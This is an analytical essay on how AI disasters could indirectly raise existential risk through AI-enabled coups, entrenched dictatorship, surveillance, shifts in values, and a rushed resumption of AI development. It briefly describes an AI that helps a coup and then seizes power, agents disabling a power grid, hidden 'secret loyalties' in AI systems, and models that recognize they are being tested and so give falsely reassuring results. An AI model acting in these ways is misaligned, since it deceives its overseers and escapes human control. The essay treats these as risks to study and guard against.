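The worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), noted that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" survived for less than thirteen years, and that the Soviet Union and China both became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. He asked whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or whether humanity was lucky. *Stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes of their downfall, and advanced AI could weaken all three.

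Resistance often succeeds because a ruler needs other people's help. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers climbed fences to get in and voted unanimously to end martial law less than three hours after he declared it. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines that obeyed only the president might have cleared the building before the vote.

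This loss of human restraint is central to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators now depend on soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these groups can refuse. A ruler with sufficiently capable AI and robots could replace them with systems loyal to one person. Strikes would no longer put pressure on the ruler, who could eventually discard even the allies who helped with the coup.

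Surveillance would also become much cheaper. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time employees for a population of roughly 16 million, and they still could not read every letter or listen to every call. AI can search nearly everything people write, and can transcribe and search nearly everything they say near a microphone. Forethought points out that many governments already have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labor, a leader could enforce obscure existing laws against every political opponent.

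Succession is a problem for dictatorships because a dictator's heirs may have different aims or fight one another for power. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI with human-level abilities in all areas could solve this problem. A regime could digitally store a detailed description of its goals, keep many copies and use error correction to prevent changes. AI systems trained to pursue those goals could then run its institutions and check one another for drift. Finnveden and his co-authors think that if such a regime also had unchallenged military and economic power, it could last for millions of years or more. The paper's claim is about what would be technically possible, so a regime would still have to want such a system and be able to build it.

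The remaining threat to a dictatorship is war. A regime that ruled the world would have no foreign enemies, but a national dictatorship would first have to gain control over other countries. Forethought suggests that very fast progress in AI could give one country such a large advantage that whoever seized power there could dominate the rest. Without such an advantage, rival states would remain, and even a stable dictatorship would not be an existential catastrophe.

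A disaster could help such a regime in several ways. Forethought cites research linking social upheaval to coups and to the gradual removal of checks on leaders, and lists AI catastrophes as a possible cause of upheaval. In one of its scenarios, which resembles the outage, a head of state brings all advanced AI under a single agency, uses it to attack the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and then invokes emergency powers. A real outage would provide the same excuse without a secret attack.

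But the disaster could also make this route less likely. People who had spent weeks without electricity because of AI agents might refuse to let similar agents run the police or the army. The ruler might hesitate too, since replacing soldiers with machines helps only if the machines keep obeying orders. Forethought notes that an AI system could help with a coup and later seize power for itself, and a ruler who had just watched agents disable the power grid would have good reason to fear this. The border strike is more worrying, because military competition might push both countries to automate quickly despite what had happened.

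### How likely is permanent totalitarian rule?

In a passage quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. This is one of the few numerical estimates of the risk, and comes to about 0.5% per century if spread evenly. Caplan admitted that it involved a good deal of guesswork. It also predates today's AI, which could make such a regime easier to establish and harder to overthrow.

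The estimate covers totalitarian rule from any cause, so AI disasters could account for only a fraction of it. For a rough sense of that fraction, suppose that a democracy leading the world in AI has a 4% chance of falling under authoritarian rule in the next decade, and that an AI disaster raises this by 75%, to 7%. If one in ten such regimes gained control of the world, and half of those could never be removed, the disaster would add 3 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.15 percentage points, to existential risk. If the disaster had a 10% chance of happening, the indirect risk would be 0.015 percentage points.

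Only the 75% comes from data, and it describes the erosion of democracy under emergencies, which is much more common than the complete loss of democracy and may have causes other than the emergencies. The chances of world control and permanence are guesses that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Someone who expects one country to gain an overwhelming lead in AI should use much higher figures than someone who expects several countries to have similar AI capabilities.

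### Could surveillance prevent the next catastrophe?

After the pandemic, people would have a serious argument for giving governments stronger powers and leaving those powers in place. Bostrom made this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, such as a way for almost anyone to make a weapon of mass destruction at home.

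Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless it has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which roughly describes the present world, states cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly doing something terrible, no world authority can reliably solve problems that require every country to cooperate, and a few people among billions would be willing to cause mass destruction. If one person can kill a billion people, catching 99% of would-be attackers is not enough. Bostrom concludes that stabilizing such a world would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance.

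A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* stresses that Bostrom's argument is conditional. He says that mass surveillance would be necessary if biotechnology allowed a single malicious act to kill billions, but he doesn't say that it already does. In a passage the comment quotes, he writes that the reason for wanting surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable, and he then discusses the dangers of both.

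A surveillance system able to stop every terrorist could also stop every dissident. Suppose worldwide surveillance would cut the existential risk from engineered pathogens this century from 3% to 1%. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, the surveillance is worth having only if it adds less than 2 percentage points to the risk of permanent tyranny. Caplan estimates that risk at about 0.5% per century, so surveillance would cancel its benefit if it made such a regime five times as likely. An increase of that size is quite possible, because the same system would remove most opportunities for organized resistance. Caplan was wary of world government as an answer to other risks.

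Another objection is that governments are themselves dangerous. *Stable totalitarianism* attributes more than 100 million deaths in the twentieth century to totalitarian regimes, far more than private terrorists have ever killed. That comparison could change if AI made pathogens easy to design, but a state that monitored everyone else would still have its own laboratories and weapons.

Critics also doubt that total surveillance is the only way to avoid disaster. Very few people want to kill huge numbers of people at random, and fewer still could do it. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, AI developers can restrict their systems' help with pathogens, and cities can improve ventilation and monitor sewage for new diseases. These measures would leave gaps, so they don't refute Bostrom's argument if the technology is truly a black ball. But they should come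 first, because they would reduce the danger from less extreme technologies without monitoring the whole population.

After a pandemic caused by an AI-enabled attack, a government could cite Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis to justify broad surveillance, whether or not the hypothesis was true. A single attack would be evidence that the world was becoming more vulnerable, but it would not show that surveillance could have prevented it, or that anyone could control the people running the surveillance.

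### Sunset clauses, courts and limits on control of AI

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Its main advantage is that the government has to win a vote to keep its powers, instead of critics having to win one to remove them. This helps in a functioning democracy, but legislators often find it safer to renew a security law than to risk blame for the next attack. After September 11, 2001, the US Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It later made fourteen of them permanent, and the other two lapsed only in 2020.

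Stricter clauses make each renewal harder. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days at first. A simple majority of the National Assembly can approve the first extension, but later ones need 60%, and no extension can exceed three months. After an AI disaster, these rules would let an emergency continue while it had broad support and let a sizable opposition end it.

Courts can help when a government breaks the rules. Peltz found that abuse was less likely in democracies with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government. Countries with these institutions are probably healthier in other ways too, so the courts may not be the only cause. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or about 13%, as unlawful. Autocratic governments made unlawful declarations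 more often. Surprisingly, declarations were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. Leaders may be tempted to skip a demanding procedure. If so, requiring more approvals helps only if a court can punish leaders who ignore the requirement.

Tighter limits on emergency powers do not necessarily lead to more deaths. In natural disasters between 1990 and 2011, the death toll for a given number of people affected was higher in countries whose constitutions gave the executive wider emergency powers. This is another correlation, but it does not support the usual claim that leaders need unrestricted powers to save people.

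Sunset clauses and court rulings work only if officials obey them and soldiers refuse orders that violate them. If AI systems took over these jobs, they would have to do the same. Forethought therefore recommends that developers train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and that outside auditors check for secret loyalties, which are hidden instructions to serve one person. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers and that no single person be able to command enough military AI to seize power.

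In Shenzhen, the United States and China discussed a rule requiring a human to be involved in military decisions made with AI. If that human is always the president, the rule prevents an accidental strike but not a coup. Requiring several officials to approve an order would help prevent both, but it would slow the response to an attack.

Forethought acknowledges that a determined leader could remove many of these limits. A government can quickly repeal its own guidelines, but it cannot change a supplier's contract terms alone, and a legislature with its own technical experts is harder to mislead. The limits would also deter leaders who would never plan a coup but might seize power if it were easy.

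Forethought advises governments not to centralize AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, and that exception is the weakest point. After the outage or the pandemic, a government could truthfully say that uncontrolled AI had just caused a national disaster, and argue, perhaps correctly, that putting the most powerful systems under one secure agency would help prevent another. But the agency's head, or the president who appointed that person, would then control the systems best suited to a coup. If centralization is unavoidable, the legislature needs to decide in advance who can inspect the agency and how many people must approve its most dangerous operations, because legislators will have little bargaining power once the emergency has begun.

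## How disaster could change the values of the society that recovers

An AI disaster could leave courts and elections intact but change the values of the people who use them. Voters who had supported free speech and foreign aid might come to care mostly about order at home, and in time judges and ministers would think the same way. This change in values could last longer than any emergency laws passed after the disaster.

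Beckstead raised this worry briefly in 2015, and the philosopher William MacAskill has since restated it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, published in August 2025, MacAskill expects the culture after a catastrophe to be "less cooperative, less trusting, less impartial, and less morally open-minded". The essay doesn't defend this at length, but the argument seems to need four premises:

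1. Present values are partly a historical accident, so a society that lost them might not get them back.
2. A disaster would shift them.
3. The shift would last until people make decisions about advanced AI that are hard to undo.
4. The new values would be worse.

Even if each of the four premises had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true would be only about 24%. In some of the other cases, values would improve.

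### Are present values an accident?

MacAskill's main example, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), is the abolition of slavery. Most large societies in history kept slaves, and before the eighteenth century hardly anyone campaigned to end slavery everywhere. MacAskill argues that without the British abolitionist movement, slavery might have lasted far into the industrial age.

The main rival explanation used to be economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery as it became less profitable. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) explains that research in the 1970s disproved this by showing that the Atlantic slave economy was still lucrative well into the nineteenth century. But historians still disagree about whether a broader change, such as the spread of Enlightenment ideas, would have ended slavery anyway.

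The historian Christopher Brown, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed about MacAskill's claim, doubts that abolition was inevitable. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Brown argued that Britain's loss of its American colonies helped turn a vague dislike of slavery into a political movement, partly because Britons wanted to restore their country's moral reputation. If Brown is right, a national defeat contributed to a major moral improvement.

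Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill credits moral reformers with abolition and neglects revolution, war and payments to slaveowners. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people freed themselves by force, and in 1833 the British government agreed to pay slaveowners £20 million, a huge share of its annual budget. Even if the objection is right, abolition wasn't inevitable, since revolts and wars can fail. But survivors of a disaster would then need a way to enforce a ban on slavery, as well as books that might preserve the argument against it.

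There is a fairly good case that slavery might not have been abolished had history gone differently. But we can't infer from one institution how much of the rest of present morality would return after a catastrophe, and present values could be accidents of history without being unusually good.

### What scarcity does to values

Values may instead depend mostly on living conditions. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued in *The Silent Revolution* (1977) that people care most about whatever is in short supply, and that the conditions of their youth shape their values for life. In surveys in 1970, people in six Western European countries picked the two most important of four national goals. Inglehart called those who chose keeping order and fighting rising prices materialists, and those who chose protecting free speech and giving people more say in government postmaterialists. Materialists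 outnumbered postmaterialists by more than ten to one among the oldest people, but the two groups were about equal among the youngest. Later surveys showed that the generations largely kept their differences as they aged.

On this theory, a power cut lasting weeks would do little to people's values, but a decade of shortages could shape the values of a whole generation. However, Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out in 1991 that the questionnaire's list of goals included prices but not jobs. When unemployment replaced inflation as the main worry in the early 1980s, fewer people chose prices and more gave a postmaterialist answer, so part of the apparent change in values came from the questions.

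In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argued that a society's tolerance depends more on whether people are getting richer than on how rich they are. In his account, people judge their standard of living against their own past and against other people. When incomes are rising, the comparison with the past is satisfying, so people worry less about others catching up and become more tolerant. When incomes stagnate, they defend their position. Friedman's evidence is mainly the history of the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and it gives no estimate of how strong the effect is. He acknowledges that the United States in the 1930s was an exception, because the Depression led to the New Deal there, while in Germany it helped the Nazis to power.

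The two theories make different predictions about a society that is poor but recovering quickly. Suppose the pandemic leaves a country much poorer, and incomes then grow by 5% a year for two decades. Inglehart's theory predicts that people who grew up during the worst years will keep putting security first, while Friedman's predicts growing tolerance. Both theories predict trouble if the economy never recovers.

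### Threat, war and the treatment of outsiders

Fear may change values even when people have enough to eat. Gelfand and a large international team tested this in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), using a survey of 6,823 people in 33 nations conducted between 2000 and 2003. A *tight* culture has many strong social norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and a *loose* culture is the opposite. They correlated each nation's tightness with its history and institutions, after adjusting for national wealth.

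| What the researchers compared with tightness | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Food deprivation | 0.52 |
| Floods, cyclones and droughts | 0.47 |
| Territorial threats from neighbors, 1918–2001 | 0.41 |
| Past prevalence of disease | 0.36 |
| Autocratic rule | 0.47 |
| Civil liberties | −0.45 |

A correlation of 0.47 means that natural disasters account for only about 22% of the differences in tightness, and there were large exceptions. Ukraine had the loosest score, despite a terrible famine in the 1930s and two world wars on its territory. Israel was also loose. Norway, a very secure democracy, scored tighter than China. The samples were small and unrepresentative, with about 200 people per nation, nearly half of them students. All the Ukrainians came from Odessa. Gelfand also warned that causation probably runs in both directions.

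*Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* tests whether a new threat tightens norms by comparing surveys of 30,431 people in 43 countries from before and soon after the virus appeared. Norms about washing hands became stricter, but overall tightness fell slightly, and most other norms showed no robust change. These results are evidence against a tightening effect in the short run, although the threat may have been too mild or too recent to change a culture.

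War produces a clearer effect. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalyzed 16 studies and found that people with more exposure to wartime violence scored 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations higher on an overall index of cooperation, a small but statistically clear difference. They were more active in their communities, for example, but no more trusting.

Much of the extra generosity went to people's own group. In studies where participants played games that involved dividing money with an anonymous partner, exposure to violence raised cooperative behavior toward members of the player's own group by about 0.25 standard deviations. The estimate for outsiders was 0.04, which is too small to distinguish from zero and is based on only four sets of results.

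In Sierra Leone, eight years after exposure to violence, victims were 23 percentage points less selfish than nonvictims toward someone from their own village, but treated people from a distant village no better than nonvictims did. Another study there found that young footballers who had seen more violence gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents, and received more yellow and red cards. In Tajikistan, where the civil war had often set neighbor against neighbor, people who had experienced violence trusted others from their own village less.

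These results only partly support MacAskill's prediction. War seems to make people more cooperative within their group and to have no average effect on trust, but Aassve and colleagues found lower trust among descendants of people who lived through the 1918 influenza. The evidence best supports a loss of impartiality, though this comes from people becoming kinder to insiders rather than crueler to outsiders.

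Bauer and colleagues also caution that violence is rarely random, so victims may have differed from their neighbors beforehand. And because each study compares people in the same society, it would miss a change that affected everyone equally. After the border strike, for instance, people throughout the neighboring country might become more hostile to foreigners.

### How long a shift would have to last

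The effects of war on cooperation can last for many years. Bauer and colleagues found no sign that these effects faded with time, though most of the studies they reviewed took place within about 13 years of the violence. A comparison over a much longer period, covering nearly 40,000 people in 35 countries in 2010, found that people whose families had suffered in past wars, including the Second World War, were more active in community groups but trusted their central government less.

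Experiences in youth may matter most. In Sierra Leone, the effects on generosity were strongest among people who had been children or adolescents during the war, which fits Inglehart's view that early conditions have lasting effects. Someone who is 15 when the pandemic strikes will reach 50, a common age for running a ministry or a large company, 35 years later. The disaster's influence on leaders might therefore peak long after its influence on the public.

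Over centuries, such effects would normally fade or be lost among other changes. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that advanced AI could end this constant change. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops with the ball in one slot. Bad values would only have to be common when the change ended, rather than last for thousands of years on their own.

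A dictator could forcibly stop a society's values from changing, but MacAskill also describes ways this could happen without one. People who no longer aged could keep their influence indefinitely. Developers could choose the preferences of new digital minds, and parents might eventually choose those of their children. People might also edit their own beliefs. A religious zealot, for example, could choose to become permanently certain, regardless of any later evidence. MacAskill recalls Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a society in which everyone was free could still end it.

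This makes the persistence premise plausible if the disaster happens shortly before advanced AI arrives, because even a ten-year shift in values could last long enough. The premise is much less plausible if AI arrives two centuries later. The argument also depends on technologies that do not yet exist, and on people using them to lock in their values. People might instead use AI advisers to question the attitudes they picked up during the crisis.

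### What would count as worse?

Almost any change in values looks like a decline to people who judge it by the values they already have. OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, remarks that the Romans probably thought they had made moral progress too. MacAskill hopes for a society that keeps exploring moral questions, but Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) argues that he has no theory of how to deal with people who seriously disagree about ends and means. For example, someone who believes that a sacred text has already settled the main moral questions may not want to keep exploring them.

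People can agree that some changes would be for the worse without settling every moral dispute. People in nearly every living moral tradition would condemn a return to slavery. A society also becomes worse in an important way if it can no longer notice its mistakes because it silences critics or drives out minorities. But a society that became more religious or less interested in wealth might not be worse.

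Tighter norms could raise or lower the risk of existential catastrophe. Looser societies were initially less successful at limiting COVID-19, and engineers in a tight society might follow safety rules more reliably. But they might also be afraid to report that their employer's AI had escaped its controls.

Smaller changes in values can matter without adding to the indirect risk. If a disaster permanently made the future a fifth less valuable, the loss would fall well below both thresholds Greaves suggests for an existential catastrophe. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that people can substantially affect the distant future in ways other than reducing existential risk, including by influencing which values become locked in. On their view, even an accurate figure for the indirect risk would leave out part of the disaster's harm.

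There may also be more room for values to get worse than to get better. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes this argument about cooperation, which it expects to help people build advanced AI without causing enormous suffering. A world of rival factions racing for control might be 10% to 1,000% worse than a cautious and cooperative one, a range so wide that it is plainly a guess. Whatever the true figures, if worse values would do more harm than better ones would do good, a disaster could raise existential risk on average even if values were equally likely to improve or worsen.

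### Human rights after 1945

The years after the Second World War are the best evidence that people can come out of a disaster with better values. In December 1948, the United Nations adopted a convention against genocide and, a day later, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No country voted against the declaration, though eight abstained. Its preamble refers to "barbarous acts which have outraged the conscience of mankind". West Germany's 1949 constitution began with a guarantee of human dignity, and Western European countries soon agreed on a human rights convention with its own court.

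Many governments did not follow the new principles. Britain and France still ruled large empires, and Black Americans in the South lived under segregation. South Africa, one of the countries that abstained, was beginning to impose apartheid. Around 12 million Germans fled or were expelled from Eastern Europe. The historian Samuel Moyn argued in *The Last Utopia* (2010) that human rights had little influence in the 1940s and became a popular cause only in the 1970s.

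If Moyn is right, people horrified by the war wrote the principles down, but a later generation did much to get them taken seriously. That generation had grown up in peace, and in Western Europe it had also seen incomes rise quickly. Moyn's account therefore fits both Inglehart's and Friedman's views, and suggests that a disaster may improve values only if a secure and prosperous period follows it.

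The outcome also depended on who won. Germany's defeat discredited its government's racial ideology, and a German victory would have spread it. The First World War was also appallingly destructive, but it produced no such agreement about what had gone wrong. Hopes for peace led to the League of Nations, while resentment in the same period helped fascist movements grow.

An AI disaster might not discredit any ideology. After the outage, people could reasonably blame carelessness, greed, weak regulation or the technology itself. The border strike might turn opinion in both countries against autonomous weapons, but it could just as easily convince each country that the other was barbaric. For values to improve, people would need to agree on what happened and why, and those best able to explain it would often have reasons to conceal what they knew.

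### A short disruption compared with a long rebuilding

If rebuilding takes centuries, the recovered society's values would depend mainly on how much of present morality people pass on. OscarD considers a nuclear war that darkens the sky and leaves fewer than a billion people alive. MacAskill and Beckstead worried that a catastrophe could destroy democracies, but OscarD thinks the least affected places would probably include Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are unusually democratic. Looting might help ruthless people at first, but cooperative communities would probably do better within a few years. Survivors would also remember democracy and the case against slavery. OscarD expects roughly similar values after recovery, but is quite uncertain.

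The geographical argument applies to nuclear winter but not to every AI disaster. Remote islands could close their borders during the pandemic, but rich democracies might suffer most in the outage because they rely heavily on digital payments and complex power grids.

OscarD also counts about four independent origins of democracy: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois, and the people of Tlaxcala in Mexico. The count comes from a list of 74 civilizations that an AI model compiled and scored, and OscarD calls the evidence weak. One democratic community among dozens would not be enough unless it was among the first to industrialize again. OscarD thinks it likely would be, because democratic institutions tend to support long-run growth.

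A simple model shows where optimists and pessimists differ. Let $v$ be the quality of present values on some agreed scale, and $m$ the average if we could run history many times. Survivors keep a share $q$ of the difference between the two. Let $g$ be any moral progress they make in the extra time before they build advanced AI. The expected change in values is then

$$g - (1 - q)(v - m).$$

Suppose present values score 70 and the average is 50. If survivors keep 80% of that difference and make no further progress, values fall by 4 points. If they keep only 20%, values fall by 16. With 10 points of progress during the rebuilding, values instead rise by 6 in the first case and fall by 6 in the second. If present values are only average, the collapse causes no expected loss.

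In *Odds of recovering values after collapse?*, Aldred (2022) asked readers to imagine 100 worlds in which 90% of people die and technology later recovers. The answers were quick personal guesses.

| Respondent | Worse values | Similar values | Better values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldred | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Sharmake | 69 | 30 | 1 |
| Charles Guthmann | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Jack_S | 45 | Left out | 55 |

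Guthmann pointed out that nobody had defined how close values must be to count as "similar", so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The disagreement isn't only about definitions, though. In the same discussion, Jack_S suspected that a different set of empires could easily have spread much worse values over the last few centuries, while David Manheim saw no reason to think that our own history had gone especially well. In the model's terms, they disagreed about whether $v$ is greater than $m$, which nobody can check without other runs of history to compare.

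A short disruption is different because nearly all of present culture survives, so $q$ is close to 1. The shift in values would probably be small, but it would almost certainly last until people made the important decisions about AI. After centuries of rebuilding, the shift could be much larger, but later events might have reversed it several times. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a short disruption adds 0.5 percentage points to existential risk if its effect on values lasts that long, with a 90% chance that it does. The expected increase is 0.45 points. If a long rebuilding adds 2 points with a 20% chance of lasting, the expected increase is 0.4 points. Short disruptions are surely much more common than collapses, and if they were ten times as likely, they would account for about eleven times as much of the total risk from changed values.

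After a short disruption, people would decide what rights to give digital beings while they were still angry at AI. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill expects nearly all future beings to be digital, and thinks that early decisions about their rights could last indefinitely. Few voters who had just lived through the disruption would want to hear that AI systems might be able to suffer. Some of their caution would be sensible, since MacAskill also warns that giving AI systems too many rights too soon could make them harder to control. For decisions like this, he suggests giving new laws a sunset clause of perhaps 20 years, by which time many voters would be too young to remember the disaster.

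## A hurried second attempt at advanced AI

If a disaster interrupted the development of advanced AI, some company or government would probably want to make a second attempt, however angry voters were, because the technology could still bring wealth and military power. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is so high that even a modest change in how carefully people make the second attempt could matter more than most of the disaster's other effects.

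### What developers would still have

In all three illustrative disasters, developers would keep most of what they need to start again. The table gives a rough judgment of each case.

| What developers need | After the outage | After the pandemic | After the border strike | How easily people could copy or replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Survive, except for copies that engineers delete | Survive | Survive | Copying takes hours |
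| Published methods | Survive | Survive | Survive | Copying costs almost nothing |
| Training data | Mostly survive | Survive | Survive | The files are large but easy to copy |
| Chips | Survive, but sit idle without power | Survive, with fewer technicians to run them | Survive unless war follows | Factories must make new ones |
| Chip factories | Stop for weeks or months | Run short of staff and parts | Survive unless war follows | Rebuilding takes years |
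| Skilled staff | Nearly all survive, but some leave the field | Some die, and others move to medicine | Survive, but more do military work | Training takes years |
| Safety knowledge | Grows if investigators publish what went wrong | Shrinks if small expert teams lose members | May grow in secret | Papers are easy to copy, but experience is not |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. At one byte each, a trillion of them fit on an ordinary hard drive. Companies have also published the weights of many capable models, so people all over the world have copies. After the outage, engineers could shut down every running agent, but no government could be sure it had found every stored copy.

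Chips would be plentiful too. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had as much computing power as more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. A government in a hurry could take over chips from other uses and assemble more computing power than any of these companies had before the disaster. Five companies held around 71% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which would make it easier for governments either to take over the chips or to lock them away.

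Safety knowledge would be harder to keep. Much of it is held by small teams who know which warning signs mattered and which tests a model had learned to pass. After a disaster, a company facing thousands of lawsuits could lay off its safety researchers or forbid them to talk, while its engineers quickly found work elsewhere.

Capability is also easier to check than safety. Developers can tell within days whether a rebuilt model writes good code, because they can run the code. Learning how the model would behave with more power and less supervision takes much longer, and the results may be falsely reassuring if the model recognizes that it is being tested. A developer under pressure could therefore restore a model's abilities and wrongly believe it had restored the safeguards too.

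The gap may be smaller if some safety comes with the training method. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports the researcher Garriga-Alonso's view that models trained on human writing now understand human values "fairly innately". If people rebuilt AI the same way, the new models would presumably understand those values too. But alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend, also requires the system to act on those values.

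### The risk over two attempts

Suppose the first attempt has an existential risk of $p$ and a separate chance $q$ of ending in a recoverable disaster. If the second attempt has an existential risk of $r$, the total risk over both is

$$p + qr.$$

Suppose $p$ is 10% and $q$ is 20%. If people hurry and $r$ is 15%, the total is 10% plus 20% of 15%, or 13%. If they take more care and $r$ is 5%, the total is 11%. Before any disaster, the choice between hurry and care changes the risk by only 2 percentage points, because a second attempt will probably never be necessary, but once the disaster has happened, it changes the risk by 10 points.

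The formula assumes that the first attempt ends in safe success, a recoverable disaster or an existential catastrophe, and that people always make a second attempt after a recoverable disaster but never a third. Relaxing these assumptions changes the result only slightly. If the chance of a second attempt were 70%, the hurried attempt would add 2.1 points instead of 3. If a second attempt were certain but had a 20% chance of ending in a recoverable disaster, a third attempt with the same 15% risk would add another 0.6 points. The formula also leaves out existential risks unrelated to building AI, such as a war during the halt.

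A more serious problem is that the disaster is evidence that AI is hard to control, as well as evidence that the world is badly run. Suppose control is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each attempt has a 2% existential risk and a 10% chance of a recoverable disaster. If it is hard, the figures are 18% and 30%. These average to the $p$ and $q$ in the example, but three-quarters of the disasters happen where control is hard. A second attempt made with the same care would therefore have an existential risk of 14%. People would have to learn a good deal from the disaster just to bring $r$ back down to 10%.

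The product $qr$ also overstates the harm the disaster causes. If a last-minute fix had prevented the disaster and the other two outcomes had kept their relative chances, the existential risk would have been 10 in 80, or 12.5%. Compared with that, the disaster raises the total risk by 0.5 percentage points when $r$ is 15% and lowers it by 1.5 points when $r$ is 5%.

### How large a jump could follow a halt?

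Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years after the outage, while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving their methods on small models. When the ban ends, a developer could quickly train a model far more capable than anything safety researchers have studied. The unused chips and methods are called an overhang. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* quotes Nora Belrose's warning that lifting a pause all at once would cause a sudden increase in capabilities.

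We can roughly estimate the size of the jump. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that new AI chips add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. For methods, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They related a model's capability $C$ to the amount of computation $F$ in its training by

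$$C = k\ln F + b,$$

where $k$ is about 0.17 and $b$ measures the quality of the methods. Better methods raised $b$ by about 0.3 a year, which is equivalent to needing only a sixth as much computation each year for the same capability.

If the total stock of chips also grew 2.5-fold a year, a two-year halt would leave developers with the equivalent of $2.5^2 \times 6^2$, or 225, times as much computation. On the capability scale, that is a jump of about 0.9 units. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, so developers could make nearly 20 months of normal progress almost at once. If chips and methods advanced at half their usual pace during the halt, developers would have the equivalent of 15 times as much computation, and the jump would be equal to about 10 months of normal progress.

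The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates for different families of models ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold one. Progress may also have sped up since then. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted a fixed set of text from the company's own code, and found that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits better algorithms with a large part of the recent growth in capabilities, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). A ban that let research continue could therefore leave a large overhang even if nobody made another chip.

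But researchers might find fewer improvements without large training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates improvements that work at any scale from those that help only when developers use a lot of computation, and finds that the second kind often brings the biggest gains. The final training run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Better methods made up for much of the difference in computation, but the most important ones work best at scale.

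Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Someone who could test it only on small models might well discard it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model AI progress on the assumption that spending on computation also produces better algorithms, so slower growth in computing power slows algorithmic progress too. On that view, the 10-month jump is a better guess than the 20-month one.

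### Do pauses cause dangerous jumps?

Little historical evidence supports a sudden jump. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped progress and better inputs then let it catch up. The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963, when drivers began to use jet engines. These had been developed for aircraft in the meantime. The record then rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite return to its old trend.

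The essay suggests several reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then replaced the halt with strict guidelines after the Asilomar conference the next year. Investors and students also leave a field that governments might ban again. And because AI developers buy so many advanced chips, chipmakers would have less reason to improve them during a pause.

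These reasons are less convincing for AI after a disaster than for a planned pause. A comment published by AI Impacts points out that progress in many fields depends on research into the technology itself, whereas AI progress may depend mostly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper. In the case of the land speed record, a war stopped the civilian activity while militaries kept improving engines. Similarly, companies might pause after the border strike while the two armies kept buying chips and funding research.

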